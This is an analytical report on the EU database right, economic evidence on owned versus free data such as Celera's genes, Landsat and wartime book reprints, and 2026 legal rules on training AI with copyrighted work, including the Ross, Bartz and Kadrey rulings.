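Critics expected the right to create monopolies over information. The Commission found no significant case in which the right had locked up data, and no evidence of serious interference with competition. Users told the consultants that, in getting access to databases, they worried much more about prices and contract terms than about any restriction in the directive. The Commission inferred that users would face much the same barriers without the right.

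Users complained that the right made licensing more complicated. Anyone trading or openly sharing a database has to clear the database right as well as copyright and any contracts, and some need legal advice. For most users the cost was small. In the online survey, 48 percent of users reported no additional costs from the right, 13 percent reported moderate costs and none reported high ones. Users in the public consultation were much more negative. Of those with an opinion, 63.5 percent thought the directive's costs outweighed its benefits, and 19.2 percent thought the opposite.

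Researchers were the most critical group. Three-quarters of respondents from academia and research thought the directive failed to balance the interests of makers and users. Only 18 percent of database users in the consultation had ever relied on the exception for teaching and scientific research, and the consultation does not show why. Few of them may have needed it, perhaps because they used free databases or had licences. The exception may also have been too narrow to help, since it lets scientists extract data but not pass them on.

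Many users may also not have known that the right existed. Fisher and colleagues found that a large share of the users they surveyed were unaware of the directive or unfamiliar with it, and might infringe the right without knowing. EBLIDA (2006), an association of European libraries, told the Commission that Europe had coped with the directive's very wide scope "by almost totally ignoring it". For example, libraries had kept linking their catalogues, although each catalogue is a database.

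Onsrud raised a similar problem in 2001, using the example of a scientist who takes measurements from tables in other people's published papers and prints them next to her own. He argued that, on a plain reading of the directive and the early court decisions, she would probably be breaking the law. Scientists did not stop comparing results, and the 2004 rulings have since weakened the argument that such tables qualify for protection. But if a right does little harm because people ignore it, that is poor evidence of what would happen if owners enforced it. AI developers that have large budgets and have copied many works would be much more obvious targets for enforcement than librarians.

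Surveys are also bad at detecting abandoned products. A company that dropped a product because it was unsure whether it could legally use the data would have had little reason to answer a questionnaire about database law. Some respondents mentioned a chilling effect, but the Commission could not measure it.

The Commission found the closest thing to lock-up in the public sector. Practitioners told it that some authorities had used the right to block the reuse of census data, official maps and traffic data. In France, a judge allowed local authorities to withhold genealogical records from a website because of their database right. The highest administrative court ended this in 2017, ruling that the right could not override the rules on reusing public information. As with fixture lists, these authorities were often the only source of the data and would have collected it even without the right.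 The 2019 open data directive has since dealt with much of this problem.

### Why the Commission credited the narrow scope

The Commission attributed the lack of lock-up mainly to the 2004 rulings. These excluded most databases whose data exist nowhere else, such as fixture lists, from the right. The right still covered publishers who gather facts from outside sources, but competitors can usually gather the same facts themselves.

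This explanation makes sense, but a right that covers little can neither lock up much data nor encourage much investment, so finding that it did no serious harm does not show that a broader right would be harmless. Rights in training data would often be broader, because they would cover text, images and recordings that people have created, and in 2004 the Court excluded investment in creating data.

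The right may also be broader than the Commission's summary suggests. Germany's highest civil court has accepted an investment of only €4,000 as substantial. An English court held that the right protects live records of football matches, such as goals, passes and fouls, because the firm recording them spends heavily on collecting the data. The Court of Justice had not ruled on whether recording an event counts as obtaining data or creating them, so the Commission recommended watching closely how the right applied to data from machines and sensors. The EU has since largely removed such data from the right's scope through the Data Act.

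Some commentators doubted that the 2004 rulings would prevent every monopoly over single-source data. They proposed compulsory licences similar to those the EU had dropped from the 1992 proposal.

### Why the right survived

In 2005 the Commission set out four options:

- Repealing the whole directive would have brought back the old national differences.
- Withdrawing only the database right would have kept the directive's stricter test for copyright, so British publishers would have ended up with less protection than they had before 1996.
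- Amending the right would have let lawmakers clarify vague terms such as "substantial investment".
- Keeping the law as it stood was the remaining option.

The Commission expected considerable resistance from the database industry if it proposed repeal, and it did not choose an option. EDRi, a digital rights group, reported in *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* that the Commission said it needed more evidence on whether the right was useful and asked for comments by 12 March 2006. It received 55 responses, including 31 from database producers, 13 from academic associations and eight from users. Most opposed repeal, and they split evenly on whether to amend the directive. The Newspaper Society, a British trade body that supported the right, objected that the Gale figures proved very little. It was correct, but for the same reason the figures cannot show that the right works.

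Twelve years later the Commission had somewhat more evidence and reached the same position. COMMUNIA had asked it to repeal the database right. Fisher and colleagues did not go that far, but they wrote that the Commission "should not overlook" abolition, given the limited positive effects they had found, and that abolition might not make the law any less certain. If the Commission preferred to keep the directive, they suggested it consider requiring owners to register their databases to get protection. The right would then go only to makers who wanted it, and users could check whether a database was protected. The register would also have supplied the statistics that both reviews lacked. They also suggested cutting the term from fifteen years to five, renewable for as long as the owner registered and deposited the database.

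The Commission adopted none of these proposals. It reasoned that small reforms would be "largely disproportionate" to the few problems that users and owners had reported, and that a large reform would need a stronger case and wider consultation. It judged keeping the law unchanged a good option because nearly everyone valued having one law across the EU and many owners valued the right itself.

The EU created the right in 1996 without strong evidence that database makers needed it, but once it existed, a lack of proven benefit was not by itself a reason to repeal it. Publishers knew what they would lose, while many users had never heard of the right. The legal scholar Mark Davison, quoted in a later version of the slides from Onsrud's talk, called the adoption of the directive a mistake and considered it almost impossible to undo: "Once created, rights cannot be done away with easily." If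 the directive had included an expiry date, publishers would have had to persuade lawmakers to renew the right without proof of its benefit.

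## What happened elsewhere when data became owned or free?

The Commission could not compare similar European databases with and without the database right, because nearly every EU country adopted it at about the same time. Economists have found better comparisons where timing, weather or war closed off some material and left similar material open. Most of their studies examine how people use data that already exist. The main exception, on Italian opera, examines whether a property right leads people to create more.

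### Owning what already exists

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each new stretch online within a day. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. It used contracts to control its data on genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass them on, and firms had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would make the same genes free by 2003.

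Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera held with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were already less promising. After Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 papers per gene.

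Two further comparisons avoid this problem. In one, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once Celera's control ended. In the other, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but known links between genes and traits remained fewer for the later group. The data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of ownership. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

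Scientists may have moved to other genes instead of doing less research, in which case the total loss was smaller. The study also does not estimate what would have happened without Celera. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. Celera may therefore have slowed work on the genes it held, about 6 percent of those known, while speeding up access to the rest.

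The damage from ownership is a little surprising because Celera and a drug company could both have profited from a licence. Williams suggests several reasons why negotiations failed. Celera did not know how much its partner would have to spend to develop a test, and a partner that explained its idea risked having Celera copy it. Academics were unsure what the contract allowed, and one wondered whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

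From 1942 the United States seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books without the owners' consent. Publishers bid for non-renewable six-month licences, and the government collected royalties for the original owners. Because a competitor could soon take over a title, the average price fell by 25 percent. Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400 a set.

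Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, measured how often later authors cited these books. They used two control groups: citations by authors writing in other languages, who gained little from cheap American reprints, and Swiss books, which the programme could not include because Switzerland was neutral. Using both comparisons, they found that English-language citations rose by about 0.2 per book per year, or 67 percent. Their estimates imply no measurable increase in citations for a book whose price did not fall, so the price seems to have mattered more than the reprinting.

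American publishers chose the titles, and if they picked books they expected to sell, the result overstates what the programme would have done for an average book. The matched control group has only 39 Swiss books, against 214 German ones. Using one control group at a time gives increases of 80 and 136 percent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The study does not test whether weaker copyright discourages new books, because German publishers had no reason to expect a war would cost them their American rights.

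### Who gains from cheap access

By 1956 both rich and poor American libraries held the reprinted German books, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book later produced more than twice as many mathematics PhDs a year as those further away. Biasi and Moser conclude that lower costs mainly helped scientists at less affluent institutions.

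Satellite images helped smaller users too. In 1972 NASA launched Landsat, the first programme to photograph the Earth's land from space, and the US government sold the images to anyone for about $10 to $50 each. Geologists found that the images showed faults in the crust, where gold often occurs. NASA planned to photograph all land, but tape recorders failed and clouds obscured some images, so some regions got usable images years after others.

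In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) divided the Earth's land into 9,493 blocks and compared gold discoveries before and after each block received its images. The rate of discovery nearly doubled, and the increase appeared after about seven years. The share of discoveries made by "juniors", small exploration firms funded by investors, rose from about one in ten to one in four. The published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, reports the same two findings.

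Established firms still made about three-quarters of the extra discoveries. Junior firms had a much larger percentage increase because they had started from almost nothing. They gained most where mining law was clear and stable, and seem to have made fewer discoveries than before in the worst-governed third of regions.

If firms moved their search from blocks without images to blocks with them, the doubling overstates the total gain, because they would otherwise have found some gold elsewhere. Nagaraj also ran a check that used each region's usual cloudiness to predict when it would get a clear image. This check found that discovery became about 6.5 times more likely, though he allows that the method may be unsuitable. In a later study, *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan report that easier access to Landsat images also raised the quantity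 and quality of research and brought in scientists with fewer resources.

### Asking permission to mine text

In some countries, researchers who can lawfully read a set of articles may also analyse them by computer. In others, including EU countries before the 2019 copyright directive, they also needed the rights holders' consent. *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) found that data mining makes up a significantly lower share of research where the law requires consent. The study covers 18,441 articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014.

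They also found that, among countries that require consent, those with a stronger rule of law do less mining, as one would expect if researchers where it is weaker ignore the requirement. Europe's librarians largely ignored the database right, which may help explain why they reported so little harm from it.

Comparing countries gives weaker evidence than comparing genes, because countries that allow mining may also have stronger computer science departments or publish more in English. An earlier paper by the same three scholars, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, sorted countries into ranked categories by how their copyright rules affect mining, which must have involved judgement where the law was unclear. The data also end before the EU's 2019 exception for research organisations. Checking whether mining in Europe has since caught up would be a good test of their conclusion.

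Research on AI training itself is newer and has so far taught us more about datasets than about the models built from them. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion images from the web. It found that fewer than 0.01 percent of the images, or under 600,000, had a clear licence for unrestricted use. Keeping only images with suitable licences left a much smaller dataset, with severe bias in what the images showed. The paper concludes that an opt-out would distort the data less than requiring permission in advance.

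Most people who post a photograph never attach a licence to it, so the 0.01 percent figure doesn't show how many owners would agree if asked. Many might, but finding and asking them is difficult. The advantage of an opt-out depends on few owners using it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes rights holders as rapidly restricting access to their data since May 2024, which affects researchers as well as AI developers.

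Opt-outs are hard to count, partly because EU countries define them differently. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Poland requires a machine-readable form with metadata, while Slovakia requires no particular form, and courts disagree on whether a statement in ordinary language is enough. Economists can't use these differences to compare models trained under different national rules, because developers train on pages from many countries at once.

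### A right that produced more operas

In 1801 Lombardy and Venetia, two Italian states that France had conquered, adopted copyright laws while other Italian states had none. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares opera production in states with and without copyright, and finds that copyright led to significantly more new operas. The new operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and lasting popularity. *Copyright and Creativity* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes this to the higher income composers could expect.

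The timing makes this better evidence than most copyright studies offer, because Napoleon's victories, not lobbying by composers, determined which states got the law. The data cover 2,598 operas in eight states between 1770 and 1900, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*. But only two states changed their law at that point, and French rule changed much else in them. Composers may also have moved to the states that protected their work, which would increase output there partly at the expense of the others.

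The opera study found a benefit from a first, basic level of copyright protection, but Biasi and Moser note in their summary of it that longer terms did not have the same benefit. This matters for training data because most of the people who would hold a new right, such as journalists and novelists, already have copyright.

### Which records fit AI training

| Record | Did the right cover existing or future data? | Were there substitutes? | Could holders refuse? | Who were the users? |
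|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database right | Both | Usually, since others could collect the same facts | Yes | Many firms and researchers, often unaware of the right |
| Celera's genes | Existing | None until the public project caught up | Yes, for commercial use | Drug companies and many laboratories |
| Landsat images | No private right | Aerial surveys, often at high cost | No | Mining firms of all sizes |
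| German science books | Existing | Few | Not during the programme | Scientists and libraries |
| Consent for data mining | Both | Few | Yes | Academic researchers |
| Italian operas | Mainly future | Other operas | Yes | Theatres |

AI training differs from all of these cases in the number of owners and users. Celera was one owner with many users, each of which had to negotiate one contract. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, but each trains on the work of millions of owners. One owner's refusal would usually do little damage, because a developer that cannot use one newspaper can use another, whereas a scientist studying Huntington's disease could not use another gene.

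The Celera record is therefore a fair guide only to rights that let a single holder refuse access to existing data that nobody else has. A publisher with the only archive in a small language would be in that position, as would a platform with years of private conversations. Even then, the loss might not last as long as it did in genetics, since a developer that gets the archive a year late can still use it in its next model. But copyright lasts for decades, whereas Celera's control lasted two years at most.

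If most owners refused at once, developers would not have enough substitute text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, or about 2 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes per token. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A rule requiring permission for every work would resemble the consent rules that Handke and colleagues studied, where the burden comes from having to ask so many people. Their result would be a fair guide to such a rule if courts enforced it and developers had no simple way to buy permission in bulk. Large developers have more money for licences and lawyers than university departments do, so results from academic data mining may overstate the effect on the biggest firms.

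Of these cases, the wartime book programme is closest to a payment right, because owners could not refuse and the government collected royalties for them. It suggests what might happen if lawmakers replaced an exclusive right in existing works with a statutory licence, which by law lets everyone use the works at a set price, as long as that price was lower than what owners charge now. Where courts decide that training is free, as OpenAI hopes American courts will, a payment right would raise the price, and the book study would suggest the opposite effect.

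Landsat shows what a government can achieve by paying for data and selling them cheaply to everyone. It is a good precedent for a publicly funded training corpus, but a much weaker one for taking rights away from private publishers, because NASA did not need property rights as an incentive to keep taking pictures.

The opera study would be a fair guide only if a training-data right covered new work and paid the people who make it enough to change what they produce. Composers in Lombardy went from no copyright to some, whereas a training right would add one more source of income to an existing copyright. And in most of the large data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, none of the money went to the original creators. An effect like the one on opera is probably most likely for costly specialist writing in fields where developers are running short of good material.

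The EU record would be a fair guide only to a right in collections that left everyone free to gather the same material again.

These percentages cannot be converted into an effect on AI progress. Williams could count the papers on each gene, but a model mixes all its sources together, and nobody can measure how much of its ability comes from one archive. Cheap data also help less when something else is scarce. Biasi and Moser found that the reprints did more for mathematicians, who need little equipment, than for chemists, who need laboratories. Early gold prospecting cost around $2 million per project a year, which a small firm could raise from investors. Training a frontier model costs far more, so free data alone would probably help an entrant in AI less than free maps helped a junior mining company.

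## Which rights over training data exist or are proposed in 2026?

Countries have come up with four kinds of rule for training AI on published work. Free use lets a developer train without asking or paying. An opt-out lets it train until the owner objects. An exclusive right requires it to get permission first, and a payment right lets it train without permission but requires it to pay. Nearly all of these rules amend or interpret copyright, and several countries, including the United States, have not settled on one.

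### Free use in Japan

Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone use a work for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article gives data analysis as an example. Reading the Times's taxi series to find out what happened to the drivers counts as enjoyment, but training a language model on it does not. The rule covers commercial developers, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

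Japan's exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs explained this limit in 2024 guidance, which does not bind Japanese courts. If a publisher sells a database for computer analysis, the exception does not let a developer copy it without paying, because the publisher would lose the sale. The exception also does not cover training a model on one illustrator's drawings so that the model will reproduce them, because people would then enjoy the drawings.

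This rule fits the incentive argument fairly well. Companies that make datasets for developers can still sell them, and nobody can charge developers for training on text that people wrote for other reasons. The rule gives less protection to a newspaper that loses readers to chatbots. Three of Japan's largest newspapers sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in August 2025, but mainly over the copying and display of articles in its answers rather than over training.

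### The EU's opt-out

The EU's 2019 exception for text and data mining allows commercial use of a page until the owner reserves its rights, after which a developer needs the owner's permission. The work of the millions of owners who do nothing therefore stays available, whereas an ordinary exclusive right would require permission from them too.

Reservations usually apply to a website rather than a work, so a developer that finds an article pasted into a forum may see no reservation. Reservations also come too late for models that a developer has already trained. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, but it does not solve either problem.

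The exception may also not cover everything that happens in training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that a memorised lyric is a copy inside the model. It held that the exception covers copying for analysis but does not cover these memorised copies. A week earlier, in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the images it learned from. The cases involved different models and statutes, so both rulings may be right. If other courts follow Munich, a developer could respect every reservation and still need licences for whatever its model has memorised.

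The European Parliament passed a resolution about generative AI and copyright on 10 March 2026. It called on the Commission to make developers identify the protected works they train on, to secure fair payment for copyright owners, and to apply EU copyright law to every generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. It rejected a single flat-rate licence for all training in favour of voluntary collective licences for each sector, under which owners would be paid but could still refuse to license their works. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which drafts nearly all EU legislation, but it came in time to influence the review of the 2019 directive, scheduled for no earlier than 7 June 2026.

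### Ross, the first American appeal ruling

American law has no special rule for training, so judges apply fair use. Its four factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. For the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new instead of serving the same purpose as the original.

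Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which lawyers use to search court opinions. The opinions are public, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which summarize each point of law, usually in 800 characters or less. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded a competitor, Ross Intelligence. Its search engine took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million opinions, without generating any text.

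To train it, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each labelled by how well it answered the question. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passage with the top label was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross thus got the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answers which question. Thomson Reuters had earlier refused Ross a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

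Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In February 2025 the trial judge, Bibas (2025), revised his own 2023 decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first American appeal decision on AI training.

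In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Westlaw's headnotes were original because editors had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to word them. It also held that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

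*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. Ross argued that its use was transformative because its customers never saw a headnote. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but found it "minimally transformative, at best", since Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help researchers find law. Ross also relied on cases in which courts had let programmers copy software to reach parts that copyright does not protect. The court answered that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying". It said those programmers had no other way to reach the unprotected parts, whereas Ross could have written its questions from the opinions it already had.

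The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are factual and Thomson Reuters had published them. On the amount taken, Ross said it had used 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, so Ross was presumably counting more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The trial judge had decided this factor in Ross's favour, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training is not fair use*. The appeal court did not, because Ross had needed none of the headnotes and each one is a complete work. The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

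The court also thought that Ross's conduct counted against the company, to whatever extent good faith still matters. Ross's staff had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one had posed as a lawyer in solo practice.

### How far Ross reaches

Critics dispute the decision on both originality and fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote has to state a rule of law briefly and accurately, which leaves its writer little freedom. The court did not decide whether copyright protects a headnote that merely repeats a judge's words, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that. If judges protect text as constrained as headnotes, they will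 probably protect much of what developers pay people to write, such as labels, summaries and model answers. The EU's database right covers very little of that material, because it does not protect investment in creating data.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected to the trial ruling on different grounds, arguing that the judge had confused the first factor, purpose, with the fourth, market harm. A use can serve a new purpose and still hurt the original's sales, and courts are supposed to consider the two separately. The appeal ruling is open to a similar complaint. Ross and Westlaw share a purpose if it is described as "helping researchers find law", but not if it is described as "teaching a program to rank passages", at least for the headnotes that Westlaw shows to lawyers. (Thomson Reuters weakened this distinction by training its own search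 tool on the headnotes.) The result therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the purpose, and the appeals court described it by looking at the finished product.

Rights holders hope courts will apply this method to chatbots. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. But the court stressed that Ross's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the pending AI cases to be early tests of the court's reasoning. Those cases include the suits against OpenAI in New York, where the ruling is persuasive but not binding.

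The reasoning would probably apply differently to a frontier developer's different products. A general model that has read the taxi series also writes code and translates letters, so it is hard to say that it shares a newspaper's purpose. A news assistant that the same company builds on that model is much closer to Ross. The point about necessity is also less damaging to frontier developers, because Ross had a free alternative, whereas openly licensed text falls far short of the amount that OpenAI reports using. However, the software cases excused copying that gave access to unprotected material, and a developer that needs a large volume of protected writing is asking courts to go further.

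### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models in June 2025, and both found for the developer on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training was "exceedingly transformative" and that both training and scanning the purchased books were fair use. He held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them.

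That left Anthropic facing a trial over piracy on behalf of a large class of owners. American law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 works covered, before lawyers' fees. At the statutory maximum, damages for those works would have been about $72 billion. A judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the final approval to July 2026.

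The $3,100 reflects what Anthropic would pay to avoid a trial on piracy, not the price of permission to train. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the owners gave up claims over past conduct only. They did not license future training or Claude's output. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer can lawfully train on a novel by buying a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scanning it. The author of a new novel earns one sale from that, and the author of an old one may earn nothing.

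Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also taken their books from pirate libraries. He found for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence that Llama hurt sales of their books. Even when prompted to reproduce the books, Llama gave no more than 50 words from any one of them.

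But Judge Chhabria thought that most developers would lose if plaintiffs brought better evidence. A model trained on romance novels could flood the market with new ones and reduce sales of the human-written novels it learned from, even if it copies none of them. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Judge Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Chhabria answered that a schoolchild cannot produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. The dilution argument accounts for the economics better, though its strength varies with the kind of book. A reader may accept a machine-written romance novel in place of a human one, but a reader who wants a particular journalist's memoir has no reason to accept a substitute.

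The rulings also conflict over lost licence fees. In *Ross*, the trial judge wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm. The two San Francisco judges refused to count lost fees because the argument is circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Courts sometimes avoid this circularity by asking whether people already buy and sell such licences. Under that test, each deal a developer signs strengthens the owners' case. Mills reports that the Third Circuit has now barred training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the court's stated holding is narrower and rests on direct competition and similarity of purpose.

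Together, the decisions leave American copyright owners with an exclusive right against a close competitor that copies their work to replace them, and perhaps against a model that floods their market. They have had little success so far against general-purpose developers that buy the copies they train on. More rulings will follow. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

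### India's plan for a payment right

In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, without giving owners a right to refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties once they earn money from their models. A government-appointed body would set the royalty as a share of revenue, and a single new organisation would collect it and pass it to owners through existing rights societies.

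The committee rejected an opt-out because small creators would rarely know about it or be able to check whether developers obeyed. It also thought individual negotiations would favour the largest companies. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

Under the plan, developers would not have to ask millions of people for permission, but officials would have to set the royalty rate and divide the money. Suppose a developer owes $10 million and trained on 100 million articles. An equal split gives every article ten cents, whether it took an afternoon or 18 months to report. Paying by how much each article contributed to the model would reward the taxi series more fairly, but nobody can reliably measure that. Paying by length or readership is simpler, though paying by readership rewards popular writing, which developers may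 need least.

### How collective and statutory licences work

In collective licensing, owners authorise a society to sell one licence covering its whole catalogue and split the income among them. Radio stations license songs this way instead of asking each composer for permission. Owners choose whether to join and may leave, so the arrangement rests on an exclusive right. The licence covers only members' works, and most works that a developer finds by crawling the web are by people who belong to no society.

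Some countries use extended collective licences. If a collecting society represents enough of the owners in a field, the law lets its licence cover non-members too, unless they withdraw. The Nordic countries have long used such licences for broadcasting, and the EU's 2019 directive permits them. Spain's government drafted an extended licence for AI training in late 2024 but withdrew it within months, after many creators objected that a society could license their work without asking them. A society that licenses everybody's work in a field is close to a monopoly, so governments usually supervise its prices through a competition authority or a tribunal.

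Under a statutory licence, the law itself gives permission, so nobody's consent is needed. The American licence for recording songs currently costs about 13 cents for each copy sold. Three federal judges set the rate, and a central body collects much of the money. Many European countries use a blunter method for private copying: they charge a levy on devices such as phones and hard drives, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds. A levy on AI developers could work similarly, without a record of who used what.

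The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries make exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author. A licence covering every work for every kind of training is not obviously a special case. Defenders of such a licence can reply that payment reduces the harm, and that owners had hardly begun to exploit their work in this way when the question arose. The Convention also stops countries from making foreign authors register before they enjoy their rights, which complicates any scheme that relies on a register to identify whom to pay.

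In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office advised against a compulsory licence for now. It preferred to let voluntary deals develop, and suggested considering extended licences for particular kinds of work if the market failed for those works.

### Britain, Australia and China

Britain has had a copyright exception for text and data mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that trains there needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out like the EU's as its preferred option. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Among those who used the online form, 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 percent supported the government's option. Creators were far more likely than others to respond, so the figures are a poor measure of public opinion, but they showed that the proposal faced strong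 political opposition. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option.

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to look at paid collective licensing. Harfield reports that opposition to an Australian proposal on AI and copyright was growing in November 2026.

China has gone furthest towards property in data as such. A policy document of December 2022, known as the Twenty Data Measures, divides ownership into three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. One dataset can therefore have several holders, as when a hospital holds its scans, a software company has the right to process them, and a third firm sells the resulting product. The document is not a statute, and although local offices register data, courts protect it mainly through competition law.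 In 2024 a Beijing court used competition law to protect a company's collection of recorded Mandarin speech, and accepted its registration certificate as initial evidence that the company held the data. Such protection resembles the EU's database right in rewarding the firm that invested, but it depends on how a competitor behaved. China has no mining exception for commercial developers, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require them to respect intellectual property.

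| Place | Rule for commercial training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Free use, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Law since 2019 |
| Singapore | Free use of anything the developer can lawfully access; contracts cannot remove it | Law since 2021 |
| United States | Free use or an exclusive right, depending on the case | Judges apply fair use; one appeal ruling, on a non-generative system |
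| European Union | Opt-out | In the 2019 directive; Parliament asked for changes in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Exclusive right | Law; government dropped its preference for an opt-out in March 2026 |
| Australia | Exclusive right | Law; government considering paid collective licences since October 2025 |
| India | Payment right | Committee proposal of December 2025 |
| Brazil | Opt-out, plus payment by commercial developers | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 |
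| China | Exclusive right under copyright, plus separate rights in data | Policy since 2022, with competition law behind it |

The table describes the law in each place, not what developers do there. Each country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so a developer can sometimes choose which law applies by choosing where to train. This is one reason the European Parliament wants EU rules to cover any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained.

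### Learnright

Most of these disputes arise because copyright regulates copying, which is almost incidental to training. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025), Malone, Pasquale and Ting propose that American law give copyright owners a new exclusive right, called a learnright, to decide whether AI developers may train on their works. People would remain free to read and learn as they always have. They argue that lawmakers left human learning unregulated when nobody could learn from millions of books at once and then compete with all their authors, and that the same freedom makes less sense for a machine that can.

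Under the *Bartz* ruling, a developer may buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train on it, and the novelist cannot object. Under a learnright, buying the book would not include permission to train, just as buying a film on disc does not include permission to show it in a cinema. The novelist would no longer need to prove that the developer's purpose was too similar or that its model had flooded the market. The argument about lost licence fees would no longer be circular, because the law would require a licence.

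The database right would not help this novelist, because one novel is not a database and its author created the text instead of collecting it. A learnright would go to people who create works, whose effort the European Court of Justice left out of the database right in 2004. A company would not get a learnright for gathering millions of public pages. A learnright would presumably last as long as copyright, in most cases until 70 years after the author's death, compared with fifteen years for the database right.

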